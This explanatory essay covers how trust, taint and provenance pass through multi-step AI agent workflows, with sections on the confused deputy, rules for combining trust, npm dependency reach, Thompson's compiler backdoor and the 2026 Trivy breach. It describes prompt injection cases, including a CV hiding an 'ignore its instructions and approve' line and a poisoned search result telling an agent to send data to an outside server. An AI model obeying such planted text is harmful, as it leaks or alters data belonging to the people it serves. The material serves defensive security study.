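# How trust and contamination pass through multi-step AI workflows

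## What it means for a step to inherit trust

A multi-step AI workflow is a series of operations in which AI models, ordinary programs and sometimes people each work on what an earlier operation produced. For example, one model searches the web, another summarizes the results, a third writes code based on the summary, and a build system ships that code to customers. Few of these steps check their inputs from scratch. A step inherits trust when people or programs rely on its output because of the material that went into it, without examining the output itself. A step can inherit suspicion in the same way. If a web page from the search turns out to be wrong, everything later steps built on it comes into question, including parts that may be correct.

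Software engineers face a version of this problem when their programs rely on libraries that strangers wrote. The problem is more complicated in AI workflows because much of what passes between steps is prose, which a model can shorten, reword or act on without leaving any trace of which sentence had which effect.

### Models, agents and the context window

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It produces a reply by repeating this prediction many times. The context window is the span of text that the model can take in at once. The model can use only this text and what it learned in training, so the instructions, the user's question, a fetched document, and the model's own earlier output must be in the window to affect the reply.

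An agent is a model together with software that lets it act. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "open this web address" or "write this file". The software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model predicts again. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice of an action at step *t* as

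*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ )

Here *f* is the model, *p* is the user's prompt, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ is the sequence of earlier actions and their results, and *M*ₜ is memory that persists across sessions. The user's request and a paragraph from a stranger's website both appear to the right of the conditioning bar, and both affect the same probability distribution over the agent's next action.

### The workflow as a graph

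A workflow can be drawn as a directed graph, with a point for each step and an arrow from step A to step B wherever B uses A's output. Data enters at sources, transformations change it, and at sinks it has consequences, such as a payment, a code release or a write to memory. Security researchers define these terms more narrowly. In *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a source is any tool whose return value may contain text that an attacker controls, and a sink is any tool whose use may have a security-relevant effect. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

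Suppose a developer at an accounting software company asks a research agent which package (ready-made code that others can install) would be good for reading scanned invoices. The agent finds a web page that recommends one. Some weeks later, a coding agent working on the invoice feature retrieves the recommendation from memory and adds the package to the product.

| Step | Takes in | Produces | Role in the graph |
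|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | – | a recommendation | source |
| Research agent | the developer's question, the page | a finding, with reasons | transformation |
| Summarizer | the finding | one sentence | transformation |
| Memory | the sentence | a stored note | sink when written, source when read |
| Package registry | – | the package's files | source |
| Coding agent | its task, the note, the files | changed product code | transformation, with a sink where it saves the change |
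| Release pipeline | the changed code | a product on customers' machines | sink |

The coding agent gets a claim about the package from the page and the code itself from the registry, a server from which developers download packages. These two separate sources come together only at the agent, so anyone deciding whether to rely on the release has to trace both.

The provenance of something is the record of where it came from and of the steps and inputs that produced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, treats an agent's run as a graph whose arrows are labeled by the kind of relationship they represent. The software around the model can log directly that the coding agent used the note and generated a change. Finding out whether the change depended on the note takes a further test, for example removing the note and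 running the step again. Finding out whether the note supports the decision requires comparing what the note states with that decision. As Wang and colleagues point out, a false item in memory can cause an action without supporting it.

### Conclusions, artifacts and actions

The stored sentence "this package reads scanned invoices reliably" is a conclusion, and it matters whether it is true. Tests of the package are evidence about that, and so is the competence of whoever wrote the page. The package's files are an artifact, and it matters whether they are genuine, meaning that they come from the maintainers named on them, and whether they are safe to run. Adding the package to the product is an action, and it matters whether someone with the authority to permit it did so.

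An accurate recommendation, an untampered file and a valid approval don't guarantee one another. A recommendation to install a package may be accurate while the registry serves a tampered copy. A manager who is authorized to approve the change may still ship malware, because signing a change request doesn't alter the files.

A claim can be true and still justify no action. A calendar tool can establish that Tuesday at three is free, but it does not follow that the user wants to book a meeting then. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, defines a claim's source authority as what the claim may justify, given where it came from. If ℓ is a label that reflects who or what made the claim, its source authority is Π(ℓ), the set of later uses that the label permits. If the user says "I live in Seattle", an assistant may update the user's profile.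 If the same sentence appears in a third party's document, the assistant may keep it as context but should not change the profile until the user agrees, even if the sentence is true. Errors occur when a stored item implies uses outside Π(ℓ), which can happen once a memory system drops the claim's source. Labels like ℓ are trust labels, metadata stating how far, and for what, one may rely on a value. The paper treats them as the output of a policy that each deployment sets for itself, so two companies could reasonably allow different uses of the same tool's output.

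In the running example, the web page's recommendation might permit the research agent to answer the developer's question or list the package for review. It does not by itself permit an edit to the product, however good the package is.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a paper on runtime authorization for agents, applies the same separation to tool calls. Write *c* for a proposed call, *O* for some outside content that the agent has read and *U* for the user's request. Then

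Induced(*c*, *O*) ⇏ Permitted_U(*c*)

A document can lead an agent to propose a call that the user's request does not cover. But a rule that barred outside content from having any influence would be useless, since agents need such content to finish ordinary jobs. An agent asked to "find the quarterly report and send it to Alice" has to search before it can know which file to send. The search result supplies the file's identifier, which the user left open. If the same result contains an instruction to send a copy to another address, obeying it would add a recipient whom the user never mentioned. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* calls the file lookup "runtime instantiation" and the extra recipient "authority expansion".

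This gives less protection when the user leaves more open. Suppose the developer had told the coding agent to "pick a suitable package for invoices and add it". The agent could then install whichever package a web page recommended without exceeding its authority, so an attacker would only need a persuasive page to get a malicious package installed. Checking that the user authorized the installation therefore doesn't replace checking the package itself.

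### Trust, integrity and taint

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on trust describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Ideally the two coincide, but either can exist without the other. Security engineers call a component "trusted" if its failure can break the system's security, whether or not anyone has grounds for confidence in it. In that sense, the company trusts the web page's author as soon as the coding agent acts on the unchecked note, even if nobody at the company has heard of him. Each step in the graph automatically relies on the steps that feed into it, but the trustworthiness of its output depends on what went in and what each step did to it.

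Engineers therefore try to keep the list of trusted parts short. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, puts the host operating system, the security policy and the program that enforces it in a trusted computing base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the security guarantees to hold. The paper leaves the model out of this base and makes no assumption about how well the model resists manipulation.

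A breach of confidentiality sends data where it should not go, as when an agent leaks the accounting company's source code to the owner of a website. Integrity concerns flow in the opposite direction, and it is breached when, for example, the website changes the source code. For inherited trust, integrity means the degree to which data is free of influence from sources that should not shape it. One attack can breach both, as when a planted instruction (integrity) causes the agent to send out a password (confidentiality).

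Taint is a mark saying that a value may have been influenced by an untrusted source. Contamination is the actual effect of a false, faulty or hostile input on a later result. In the running example, the finding, the summary, the note and the code change all carry taint once someone classes the open web as untrusted, even if the page is correct and contains nothing hostile. Cai and colleagues show that a taint path can establish little about contamination. A tracker that records only which tools ran will flag every run in which a web-reading tool feeds a report-writing tool. This includes attacks that use a page to insert text into the report, but also ordinary research in which nothing harmful passed between the tools. Their own taint labels record the event that introduced the data and add a confidence score between 0 and 1.

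Contamination also occurs without taint. For example, a rightly trusted maintainer can make a mistake, and the faulty code ships without any tracker marking it.

### Why origins blur inside a model

A tracker can follow a value from one variable to the next in an ordinary program, but it has nothing comparable to follow inside a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the model's input as a single stream of tokens in which trusted and untrusted material go through the same processing. It contrasts this with web browsers, where a script usually arrives from an explicit address over an authenticated connection. Untrusted text can also influence what a model does without any of its words appearing in the output. In one test case from Cai and colleagues, a poisoned search result is worded as a compliance update and contains an instruction to send all results to an outside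 server first. The agent then calls a different tool than it normally would. To show that the search result was responsible, the auditor has to replace it with neutral text and see whether the agent still makes the call.

Prompt injection exploits this mixing. OpenAI defines it as placing instructions in external content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, can be prevented because a database can receive the query and the user's text separately and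 will never execute the text. A model only predicts the next token, so it has no such division to enforce.

Developers wrap each piece of text in tags that mark its source, such as the user or a tool, and train models to rank the tags. It may be most accurate to say that models respect a text's origin unreliably. OpenAI reports that most attempts it knows of to extract secrets through ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses, but one attack from 2025, an email written as a routine follow-up from a colleague, worked in half of the tests. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from the tag around it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) states that a model treats all the text in its context as equally authoritative, which is probably too strong given the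 refusals OpenAI reports.

### The confused deputy

This danger predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, recorded usage statistics in a file in the system directory, so administrators gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

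Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from two sources, the administrators and the user, and could not indicate which one a request used. A patch let it switch between the two, but this soon proved inadequate because some applications needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the destination file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally defined when a program is free of such attacks and related this to integrity in the information-flow sense.

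The coding agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the company's permission to change the product, but a stranger's page supplied the name of the thing to add. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that designers can reduce the risk but cannot remove it, unlike in the classical case. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

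The rule is easy to apply to the research agent, which reads the open web and therefore gets no access to the product's code. The coding agent never opens the web page, but instead reads one sentence from the company's own memory. The rule restrains the coding agent only if the workflow still has a record, after summarization and weeks in storage, that the sentence came from outside the company.

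## How trust combines along a chain

Suppose the company does keep the record, so that the coding agent's note about the invoice package still carries its history of a web page, a research agent, a summarizer and some weeks in memory. Someone still has to decide from this history how far to rely on the note. Computer scientists have proposed several rules for this, which disagree because they measure different things. Some treat trust as a rank, like a security clearance, and others as a probability. One method stores the combination as a formula and calculates a value only when needed.

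### The weakest link

The weakest-link rule grew out of research on keeping secrets. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave every file, variable and user a security class and wrote *A* → *B* if information in class *A* may flow into class *B*. An operator, ⊕, gives the class of anything computed from several inputs. A value computed from inputs in classes *A*₁ to *A*ₙ may enter a file of class *B* only if

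*A*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *A*ₙ → *B*

A report that draws on medical and financial records, for example, may go only to places cleared for both. The classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class that data from both may flow into. The operator ⊕ returns that class.

Denning argued that the relation → has to be transitive. If a program may copy data from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*, then banning copies from *A* to *C* achieves nothing, since the program can go through *B*. With transitivity, any sequence of secure operations is also secure, so a system can check each step on its own without examining the whole chain.

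Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, credit Biba with first noticing that integrity is the mirror image of secrecy, so that the same kind of rule can protect it. A mixture of secret and public material is secret, and a mixture of vetted and unvetted material is unvetted. If *i*(*x*) is the integrity level of *x*, then

*i*(result) = min( *i*(*x*₁), …, *i*(*x*ₙ) )

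Biba's integrity policies of 1977 differ in what happens when a program reads something below its own integrity level. Under strict integrity, the system refuses the read. Under the low-water-mark policy, the read succeeds, but the program's level falls to that of what it read, and it may then modify only things at or below its new level. The ring policy lets a program read anything and keep its level, which leaves the programmer responsible for checking the input.

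The following example applies the low-water-mark policy to two agents at the accounting software company. There are two levels, "company" and, below it, "web", and only an agent at company level may change the product.

| Event | Coding agent's level | Testing agent's level |
|---|---|---|
| The coding agent reads its task | company | company |
| The coding agent reads the note about the package | web | company |
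| The coding agent writes a to-do list, which gets the level "web" | web | company |
| The testing agent reads the list | web | web |

Neither agent can now change the product, even if the list contains only a reminder to rename a folder. This problem is called label creep, and it happens because levels fall with each contact and the rule never raises them again, so nearly everything eventually has the lowest level. Sabelfeld and Myers describe the same effect for secrecy, where labels creep upward, and conclude that it makes labeling at run time too restrictive for general use.

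A tracker that labels only the values a program copies can miss other ways that one value influences another. In Denning's example, "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0", someone who knows that *b* was not zero beforehand can tell from *b* afterwards whether *a* was zero, even if the assignment never ran. A web page can compromise integrity in the same way by persuading an agent to skip a security test.

Language models make the problem worse because they mix their sources, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes separating them again as an open research challenge. Until someone solves it, a cautious tracker has to give each output the lowest trust level found anywhere in the context window, so one forum post among fifty vetted documents lowers the answer to the forum post's level. This can make an agent much less useful. For one agent design, Girrens and Wang (2026) found in *SPA* that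 turning on information-flow checks cut the share of benchmark tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%.

Timing is also a problem. Security researchers at Stony Brook University describe "self-revocation", in which a program loses its privileges partway through a job and fails in ways its developers never planned for. They still rate the low-water-mark policy as more usable than strict integrity because it allows every safe operation to finish. In the table, the coding agent could have finished its edits if it had made them before reading the note.

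The minimum also ignores mistakes that a step makes by itself. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that a system can damage integrity without any outside contact by computing something incorrectly. If a summarizer reads only vetted documents but gets a figure wrong, its output still gets the highest label, and the output of a chain of fifty such summarizers gets the same label.

### Multiplying success rates

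Multiplication does take the length of the chain into account. Suppose that step *k* turns a correct input into a correct output with probability *p*ₖ, and that no later step repairs a mistake. The chance that the whole chain is correct is then

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Five steps at 0.95 give 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and twenty steps give about 0.36. Taking the minimum would give 0.95 in both cases.

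People who use this formula usually measure each step's success rate separately, but multiplying those rates is valid only if the errors are independent. They may not be, especially if every step runs on the same model. Suppose each of five steps fails on 5% of documents. The chain is right 95% of the time if all five fail on the same documents, such as bad scans, but only 75% of the time if no two steps fail on the same document. Independent errors would give 77%, near the bottom of that range. Errors that occur together therefore make a chain more reliable than the product suggests, although they also make later steps less likely to detect earlier mistakes.

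Corrections change the result more. Let *q*ₜ be the chance that the work is correct after step *t*, *p* the chance that a step keeps correct work correct, and *r* the chance that it repairs faulty work. Then

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *p* *q*ₜ + *r* (1 − *q*ₜ)

With *p* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.5, the chance of a correct result after five steps is 0.91, compared with 0.77 without repairs. A longer chain does hardly any worse, because *q* levels off at *r* / (1 − *p* + *r*), or about 0.91. It levels off at 0.67 if steps repair only one fault in ten, and falls toward zero if they repair none. Estimating how often later steps catch mistakes is therefore at least as useful as adding another decimal place to each step's accuracy.

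Multiplying the steps' reliabilities works for a linear chain, but where agents keep reading one another's messages, an error can spread more like an epidemic. The calculation also assumes that errors are accidental. If a research agent draws correct findings from 95% of ordinary web pages, that rate doesn't predict how it will handle a page whose author has spent a week testing the page against it.

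### Discounting a witness

Suppose a witness who is right 80% of the time reports something with 90% confidence. Multiplying the two gives 0.72. Most of the remaining 0.28 reflects doubt about the witness, which is not evidence for the opposite claim, so 0.28 is not the chance that the report is false.

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, keeps these apart. An opinion consists of three numbers that add up to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, where uncertainty stands for missing evidence. Say the company's trust in its research agent as a witness has a belief of 0.8, and the agent's opinion that the package reads invoices reliably is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The company's own opinion, after discounting, is

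*b* = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
*d* = 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04
*u* = 1 − 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.24

There is strong evidence for the claim, almost none against it, and considerable uncertainty. To get a single probability, we split the uncertainty between true and false using a base rate, which is how likely such a claim would be without any evidence. If half of all packages of this kind read invoices reliably, the probability is 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.84. If only a tenth do, it is about 0.74.

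Adding another intermediary with a belief of 0.8 gives (0.576, 0.032, 0.392). As the chain gets longer, the result approaches (0, 0, 1), which is complete ignorance. That seems right for a rumor passed along by many people, whereas multiplication alone would rate it as almost certainly false.

This form of discounting treats a witness who often lies the same as one nobody knows anything about, because it turns both distrust and ignorance of the witness into uncertainty. It also needs a source for its numbers. A company can count how often its research agent's past findings held up, but if the agent simply writes "90% confident", there may be no count behind the figure. The calculation also assumes that one party can pass its trust in a witness on to another, which some computer scientists deny.

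### Whether trust passes from one party to the next

*Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997) objects to any account of trust in which Alice automatically trusts Carol whenever Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol. Under such an account, Bob can add to Alice's trust assumptions without her consent, and perhaps without her knowledge. If Bob decides to trust someone Alice believes is an attacker, Alice trusts the attacker too.

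Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, restated the argument as a flawed proof. He defines trust as a rule of inference: Alice trusts Bob about *X* if, whenever she believes that Bob says *X*, she comes to believe *X*. Suppose that Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol, and Alice hears Carol say *X*. Alice reasons that if Bob knew what Carol had said, he would believe *X*. She considers Bob competent on the subject, so she should believe *X* too. Christianson noticed that this proof does not depend on Bob being honest.

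In his counterexample, Carol holds Bob's secret backup key and is about to lose power while Bob is offline. She can publish the key so that Bob can still get it, or destroy it so that nobody else can. Bob's security policy determines which she does, but Alice doesn't know the policy. Carol gives Alice a number and asks her to tell Bob that it is his key. Alice believes her, but Bob knows that this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Bob has said nothing to anyone, so he has not betrayed Alice's trust, yet Alice now has a false belief. Her mistake was to assume that Bob would take Carol's words as she did, when his interpretation depends on things he knows about Carol and has kept to himself.

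In another of Christianson's examples, Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always looked after his car well. Carol does so because she is attracted to Bob, and Alice gets worse service. Bob was right to trust Carol and was honest with Alice, but his recommendation still turned out badly for Alice. Similarly, a website may have given a research agent reliable information for years because its author had nothing to gain from misleading the agent, but that record is little help once the author has a package to promote.

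The usual reply is that people do pass trust on, even though it isn't transitive in the mathematical sense. A passage quoted in Open Measure's dictionary entry *Trust Transitivity* gives the example of asking a friend about a plumber and using the answer to form a preliminary opinion. The passage separates trust in a person from trust in that person's recommendations. The friend might be a terrible plumber but an excellent judge of plumbers, and only that judgment matters to someone looking for a plumber.

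The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Christianson and Harbison object to trust that spreads without Alice's agreement, whereas in the plumber example she chooses whom to ask and about what. Christianson's definition limits trust to some subject *X*, and he allows Alice to add assumptions about whose statements she will accept. He also mentions a transitive version called Trust*, in which each party accepts liability if the next one fails. Discounting trust along a chain thus seems legitimate if each link covers the purpose at hand and the person relying on the chain has agreed to accept recommendations of that kind. For example, a developer who trusts a research agent to find candidate packages has not agreed to trust every forum the agent consults.

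Reliance, on the other hand, passes down the chain whether anyone agrees to it or not. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, Alice relies on Carol even if she has never heard of her. But Christianson points out that reliance need not involve trust. If Bob issues a security certificate based on tests that Carol ran, and the tests are public, Alice can rerun them herself.

### Two reports from one source

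So far each conclusion has rested on a single line of testimony. Suppose the research agent finds two articles that recommend the package, and such articles are wrong 10% of the time. If the authors tested the package separately and their errors are independent, the chance that both articles are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If both authors copied the same press release, the articles are right or wrong together, so the chance that both are wrong is still 0.1.

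Suppose that before reading anything, the developer thinks the package is equally likely to be good or bad. One article raises the chance that it is good to 0.9. Two independent articles raise it to about 0.99, but two copies of the same article leave it at 0.9. The two articles may be identical word for word in either case, so she can't tell from their agreement which figure applies. She needs to know where each author got the information.

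Subjective logic has the same problem. It has a separate rule for fusing opinions from independent witnesses. Applying that rule to two copies of the opinion above changes (0.72, 0.04, 0.24) to roughly (0.82, 0.05, 0.14), which reduces uncertainty by more than a third without any new evidence.

Duplicates can arise in an AI workflow without anyone intending to deceive. If the coding agent retrieves both the research agent's full finding and the one-sentence summary of it, it has two differently worded documents that make the same claim based on the same evidence. Deliberate duplication is also easy. Christianson observes that it is hard to know online whether two parties are the same, and that an attacker who has lost Alice's trust under one name can return under another. He compares the use of many such identities to ballot stuffing. For example, ten glowing reviews of a package might all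 come from its author.

### Keeping the sources in the formula

A single score has no room for the fact that two reports share a source. Database researchers have a method that does. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, attach a symbol to each row of a database and record how a query combines the rows. If a result needs two rows together, their symbols are multiplied, and if it can come from either of two rows, their symbols are added. "*a* and *b*, or *c*" becomes

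*a* · *b* + *c*

A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that obey most of the familiar rules of arithmetic, including *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *ac*. Subtraction and division need not be possible. One can keep the formula in symbols and evaluate it later in whichever semiring suits the question. Green and colleagues showed that methods developed separately for incomplete databases, probabilistic databases and databases with duplicate rows are all cases of the same calculation.

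For example, two sets of evidence each support the conclusion "this package can read our customers' invoices". The first combines *a*, the company's own record that customers send invoices as scanned PDFs, with *b*, the web page's claim that the package reads scanned PDFs. The second is *c* alone, a contractor's report that the package worked on a sample of the invoices.

| | Confidence | Trust level |
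|---|---|---|
| Value of *a* | 0.9 | high |
| Value of *b* | 0.8 | low |
| Value of *c* | 0.7 | medium |
| "And" means | multiply | take the lower |
| "Or" means | take the higher | take the higher |
| *a* · *b* + *c* | max(0.72, 0.7) = 0.72 | max(low, medium) = medium |
| After withdrawing *c* | 0.72 | low |

Now suppose the contractor admits to making up the test. To withdraw *c*, we set it to zero, the value for "no support", and evaluate the formula again, without repeating the original work. The confidence doesn't change, because the best line of support didn't go through the contractor. The trust level falls from medium to low, because the conclusion now depends on a web page. Green and colleagues developed the method for a system that let separate databases share their contents, partly to handle such deletions and conditions on which data to trust.

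The confidence column gives the strength of the best single line of support, not the chance that at least one line holds. That chance would be 1 − 0.28 × 0.3, or about 0.92, if *a*, *b* and *c* were independent. Calculating it safely requires checking the whole formula for symbols that occur more than once.

A formula that records how a result was derived can reveal shared sources. In *Principles of scalable data management*, Gatterbauer explains that 2*r*² + *rs* means the result can be derived in three ways, two of which use *r* twice and one of which uses *r* and *s* once each. If *r* is a press release and two articles copied it, their combined support is *r* + *r*, and withdrawing *r* removes both terms. If the confidence in a sum is that of its highest term, *r* + *r* gets the same confidence as *r* alone, so the copies add nothing. Multiplying confidences within a derivation, however,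 counts a repeated source more than once. If the confidence in *r* is 0.9, a derivation that uses it twice gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is too low because both uses are right or wrong together.

The formula is hard to get when a language model produces the conclusion. A database engine records exactly which rows it joined, but a language model that has read *a*, *b* and *c* doesn't reliably report whether it needed all three. If this is unknown, the cautious choice is to record *a* · *b* · *c*, which for trust levels is the weakest-link rule again. The basic method also covers only conclusions that follow from the presence of data. It doesn't cover "No one has reported malware in this package", because that follows from an absence of reports and a single new report would overturn it.

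### Which rule suits which kind of trust

The weakest-link rule is a poor fit for judging whether a conclusion is true. Suppose an anonymous post reports a bug and three laboratories then reproduce it separately. Confidence in the bug should rise, but the rule takes the minimum trust across all the sources, so it would stay at the level of the anonymous post. It is better to discount each line of testimony, combine the independent lines, and keep a formula of sources to identify which lines are independent. Multiplying trust across steps works well enough for a routine chain if someone has measured how often steps make and repair errors, and if nobody is attempting deception.

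Artifacts are different because one bad part can compromise the whole. If one of a product's hundred packages steals passwords, the quality of the other ninety-nine doesn't make the product safe. For tampering, a product should therefore get the lowest integrity of anything that went into it, including the tools that built it. Multiplying makes sense for accidental bugs, because a company can estimate their rates from experience. The formula of sources also shows which products to recall when a component turns out to be malicious.

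Actions depend on permission, and permission doesn't accumulate. Ten web pages that recommend installing a package have no more authority over the company's code than one does. The natural rule is to keep only the uses that every link in the justification allows. With Π(ℓ) as the set of uses that a label permits, a chain of claims with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ permits

Π(ℓ₁) ∩ … ∩ Π(ℓₙ)

When trust is expressed as a set of permitted uses instead of a rank, the weakest-link rule allows only the uses that every link in the chain permits. For example, suppose a web page may support an answer or a list of candidates, and a memory may support a list of candidates or a reminder. If a note about a package passes through both, it can be used only to add the package to a list of candidates.

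The same formula has to apply only to the claims offered as grounds for an action. When a developer asks an agent to add a suitable package, for example, the formula applies to the developer's request but not to a web page that only supplies the package's name. If the formula applied to everything an agent had read, label creep would return, and an agent that had opened one web page could do almost nothing.

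## Transitive trust in software dependencies

One tampered component is enough to compromise a product, so the accounting company needs to know everything that went into its invoice feature before shipping it. The coding agent added only one package, but a package usually comes with a manifest, a file listing the other packages it needs, and each of those has a manifest too. The package manager, the program that installs packages, follows the whole chain of manifests and downloads every package they list. A transitive dependency is a component the company relies on only because another component relies on it.

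Installing one package therefore means relying on all the others and on their maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) reported in *Small World with High Risks* that on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, every package in an installation could run a script with the user's permissions. JavaScript also had no way to give packages different privileges within a program, so a package that only formatted dates could read any file that the invoice feature could.

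### How trust spreads through npm

Zimmermann and colleagues drew npm as a graph with an arrow from each package to the packages it depends on. Their data ran to April 2018 and covered 676,539 packages, about 5.4 million releases and 199,327 maintainers. Following the arrows forward from a package *p* gives the packages that a user implicitly trusts by installing it. Following them backward gives its reach, PR(*p*), which is the set of packages that depend on *p* directly or indirectly. A maintainer *m* has the combined reach of every package that *m* can publish:

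MR(*m*) = ⋃ PR(*p*), over all packages *p* that *m* can publish

| Measure | Finding for 2018 |
|---|---|
| Packages trusted in one installation | 79 on average |
| Maintainers trusted in one installation | 39 on average |
| Package reach | 134,774 to 166,086 packages for each of the top five |
| Maintainer reach | more than 10,000 packages for each of 391 maintainers |

Twenty maintainers together could reach more than half of all packages on npm. They were selected one at a time, each being the person who extended the group's reach the most. This method doesn't always find the group with the greatest reach, so a different twenty might reach more.

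The average package had 1.3 direct dependencies in 2011 and 2.8 in 2018, and this modest increase compounds at every level. If each package brought in 1.3 new ones, four levels of dependencies would total about 8 packages, compared with about 94 if each brought in 2.8. Real dependencies overlap, and many packages have none, but the calculation shows roughly how a few extra lines in each manifest can multiply the code that a user has to trust.

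The number of maintainers matters because an attacker needs only one of their accounts. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of being taken over in a given year, independently of the rest. With 39 accounts, the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.999³⁹, or about 3.8%.

Reach counts the packages an attack could affect, which may be far more than it would affect. For example, a program may never call the faulty part of a package it has installed, although a malicious installation script would run anyway. The averages are also old and come from npm, so they may not hold for other ecosystems. The core of Spring, a popular Java framework, brought in ten other packages, while Express, a comparable JavaScript framework, brought in 47.

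The general pattern is not limited to npm. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (Decan, Mens and Grosjean, 2017) covers the registries of seven programming languages, which held more than 830,000 packages and 20 million recorded dependencies between releases. Most packages depended on others, and most of those dependencies were on a small proportion of packages. The paper classes a high proportion of packages as fragile because the number of transitive dependencies was high and rising.

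This concentration helps attackers, but it also gives defenders a short list of things to check. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts. Vetting code would take more work, because one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would contain over 100,000 changed lines in total.

### A fault that the source code doesn't show

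Someone who reads every line of every package still hasn't checked the tools that turn source code into a program. Thompson used the compiler to show why this matters in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates human-readable source code into a binary, the instructions that a computer runs. The C compiler was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler to produce each new one.

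Suppose someone alters a compiler so that it inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords at login. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can find the alteration. Thompson then adds a second alteration, which inserts both alterations whenever the compiler compiles a compiler. Once the altered binary is in use, the attacker can remove both alterations from the source. Other programmers who use that binary to compile the clean source will still get a compiler that tampers with the login program and with the next compiler.

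Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Reading the source would not reveal the fault, because it survives only in the binary. Thompson added that the same kind of fault could exist in other programs that handle programs, down to processor microcode, and would be harder to detect at lower levels.

Taken literally, his conclusion rules out nearly all software. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offered a test that requires much less. Let *s* be the compiler's source code, *A* the binary under suspicion and *T* a second compiler from a different origin. Write C(*X*, *s*) for the binary that compiler *X* produces from *s*. In the simplest case, *A* reproduces itself, so that C(*A*, *s*) = *A*. The tester then compiles the source twice:

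*B*₁ = C(*T*, *s*)
*B*₂ = C(*B*₁, *s*)

The first result, *B*₁, will normally differ from *A*, because *T* translates the same source into different instructions. But if nobody has tampered with *A*, then *A* and *B*₁ are two translations of the same program and should give the same output for the same input. Compiling *s* with *B*₁ should therefore produce a file, *B*₂, that is an exact copy of *A*. If *A* contains something that isn't in *s*, *B*₂ will lack it and so differ from *A*.

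The test assumes that *T* doesn't contain the same hidden alteration as *A*, which it might if it descends from *A*. *T* may have other faults, provided they don't affect this compilation. Compilation must also give identical output each time, because even a timestamp in the file would cause a false alarm. The tester needs a computer and a comparison program that nobody has tampered with. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so malicious code written openly in *s* would pass.

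Under those conditions, an attacker can escape detection only by compromising two unrelated compilers in compatible ways. Defenders are much better off than Thompson's conclusion implies, though few companies will run such a test on every tool in their build process.

### From Trivy to Checkmarx and LiteLLM

In March 2026, attackers got malicious code to the users of several projects through a much simpler route than Thompson's. Trivy, an open-source scanner maintained by Aqua Security, searches software for known vulnerabilities, and many projects run it automatically whenever they build a release. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers took an access token from Trivy's own build system in late February. The Trivy team replaced its credentials around March 1 but missed some.

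On March 19, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected nearly all the version tags of a ready-made build step that runs it. A tag is a name for a particular version of code, but anyone with sufficient access can point it at different code. Projects that used the same tag as the day before got the attackers' code, even though their own files had not changed. The malicious code ran before the real scan, so users still saw the results they expected.

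The European Commission was among the organizations using the malicious Trivy. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, found that the Commission had received it through normal software updates. On the same day, March 19, the attackers obtained a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. They used it to copy data relating to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service. The sites stayed online and unaltered. The first alerts came on March 24. CERT-EU has high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy, based on the timing, the kind of credentials they sought and the version in use.

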